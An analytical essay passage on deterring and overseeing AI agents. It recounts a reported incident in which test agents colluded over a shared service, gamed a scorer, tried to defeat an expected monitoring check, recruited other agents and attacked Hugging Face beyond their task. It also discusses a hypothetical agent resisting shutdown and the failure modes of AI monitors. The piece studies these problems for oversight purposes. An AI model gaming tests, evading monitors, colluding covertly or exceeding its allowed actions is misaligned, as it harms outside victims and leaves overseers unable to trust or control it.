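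A model that recognises a test may still misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and they misbehaved because they were trying to pass. The attack also showed that testing can be dangerous. Unlike a typical job interview, a test of what an AI agent can do may put outsiders at risk, because it may require giving the agent working tools.

### What a model could stake

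In the rent example, the employer could remove the rent by charging the employee an entry fee of 2, like the one Becker and Stigler proposed for police officers. A model has no money to pay such a fee. Phelps describes blockchain schemes in which operators of AI agents deposit digital tokens and lose them if the agents perform badly. He is enthusiastic about them but acknowledges that most of the penalties fall on the operator. Such a bond gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent, and a bond posted by an AI developer would give the developer the same reason to supervise its models.

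A model could in principle stake computing time, access to tools or its continued operation, but the threat of losing these would deter it only if it was disposed to protect them. Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down, so a developer that created this disposition would weaken its most important safeguard.

It is also unclear who would bear the loss. If one copy of a model breaks a rule and the developer shuts it down, thousands of identical copies may continue to run. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had led it. This prevents the model from doing further harm, but we have no evidence that the prospect of deactivation would have deterred it. A model's behaviour may not show whether such a threat deters it, because a model that writes about what it stands to lose may only be repeating a pattern from its training.

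Kolt sees similar problems with fines, imprisonment and public shame. Developers therefore rely mainly on restricting what a model can do and stopping it when it goes wrong. These measures do not depend on the model's goals, but they fail if the model gets around the restrictions or if nobody notices a problem in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. About 700 then took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face.

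Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many of them had been attempting impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from this group. The agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

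The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent much of their later effort trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. Here, expecting to be monitored led the agents to worse misconduct, because they tried to get around the monitor instead of giving up.

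These agents were highly skilled, so their case differs from the harm through incompetence that Kolt argues AI agents often cause. They also had the sense of implied limits that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to build. They were told to use only a specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their traces that the attack was outside their task. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* reports that at least one agent declined to take part and described the activity as malicious. Some agents could therefore apply the relevant norm, but most that recognised it did not follow it.

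OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Its agents began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and had it rebuilt. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

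Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. People had seen the messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood their significance. Some of the failure was therefore an ordinary problem of overseeing staff.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of reasoning traces. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans, but a company can more easily design a monitor for an incident it already understands than for one it has not yet seen.

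### Supervising many agents at once

Copies of the same model tend to respond to the same message in the same way, though supervisors often assume that mistakes are roughly independent. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of misbehaving, about 12 would do so. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

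The agents also overcame a free-rider problem. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help only the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. They told one that its score was already lost, so it would sacrifice nothing by helping. The threat of a worse score no longer deters an agent in that position, much as liability does little to deter a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. However, one agent abandoned an experiment because it might spoil its own result.

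Cooperation among agents is bad for their principal when it goes against the principal's wishes, as in Tirole's example of the supervisor who sides with the worker. The cooperation here may have come from training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they extended the habit to channels it had not approved. A developer that trains agents to cooperate therefore has to monitor groups as well as individuals, since a message that looks harmless in one transcript may be part of a larger plan.

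Having many agents also makes alerts harder to use. Suppose 200 of 20,000 agents misbehave, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It will raise 180 genuine alerts and 396 false ones, so staff who investigate an alert will usually find nothing wrong. They may then dismiss alerts too quickly.

People cannot read all the transcripts. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on how hard it is for people to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. Another AI model can read the transcripts, but it may have the same weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of misconduct will together miss only 4 percent if their misses are independent, but still 20 percent if they share the same blind spots.

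METR had to rely on AI analysts to complete the investigation in the time available, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data at one point, invented differences between two datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. METR didn't catch any of them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

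The investigation was also too narrow to explain why the agents behaved as they did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of how training reinforced the cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such causes too, which could take weeks or months.

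### Who pays for oversight

In six days, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. METR's analysts went over the same material repeatedly, so routine monitoring should be much cheaper per transcript, but it has to cover far more agents. Developers that act on alerts will also sometimes interrupt valuable work for nothing. OpenAI, for example, now expects its staff to pause an activity after a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

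A developer gets some of the benefit of overseeing its own models. Agents that cheat make its test results misleading, and agents can also attack the developer, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. A developer therefore has reason to pay for some oversight even if its rivals do not. But much of the benefit goes to outsiders, who avoid becoming victims, and to rivals, who avoid a backlash against the whole industry and can copy any monitoring methods the developer publishes.

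In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-developer game, a developer would do better by paying for thorough oversight only if its own benefit from that oversight rose by more than 2. This could happen if victims of such attacks could recover large damages from careless developers.

People in the field disagree about whether developers are in this position. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that they are in one. He thinks the danger is now so great that it would be rational for a company to unilaterally stop developing more capable models, and that this would make it easier for others to stop.

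Suppose the danger reduces each developer's payoff from 3 to 0.5 when both cut, while a lone investor still gets 1. A developer would then do better to invest if its rival cut. If its rival invested, it would also do better to invest in the assurance version, but in the other version it would still prefer to cut.

But a careless rival's models also endanger the developer that invests, so the same danger would probably lower the payoff of 1 too. Irving's argument is therefore stronger if one developer can remove much of the danger by itself. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.
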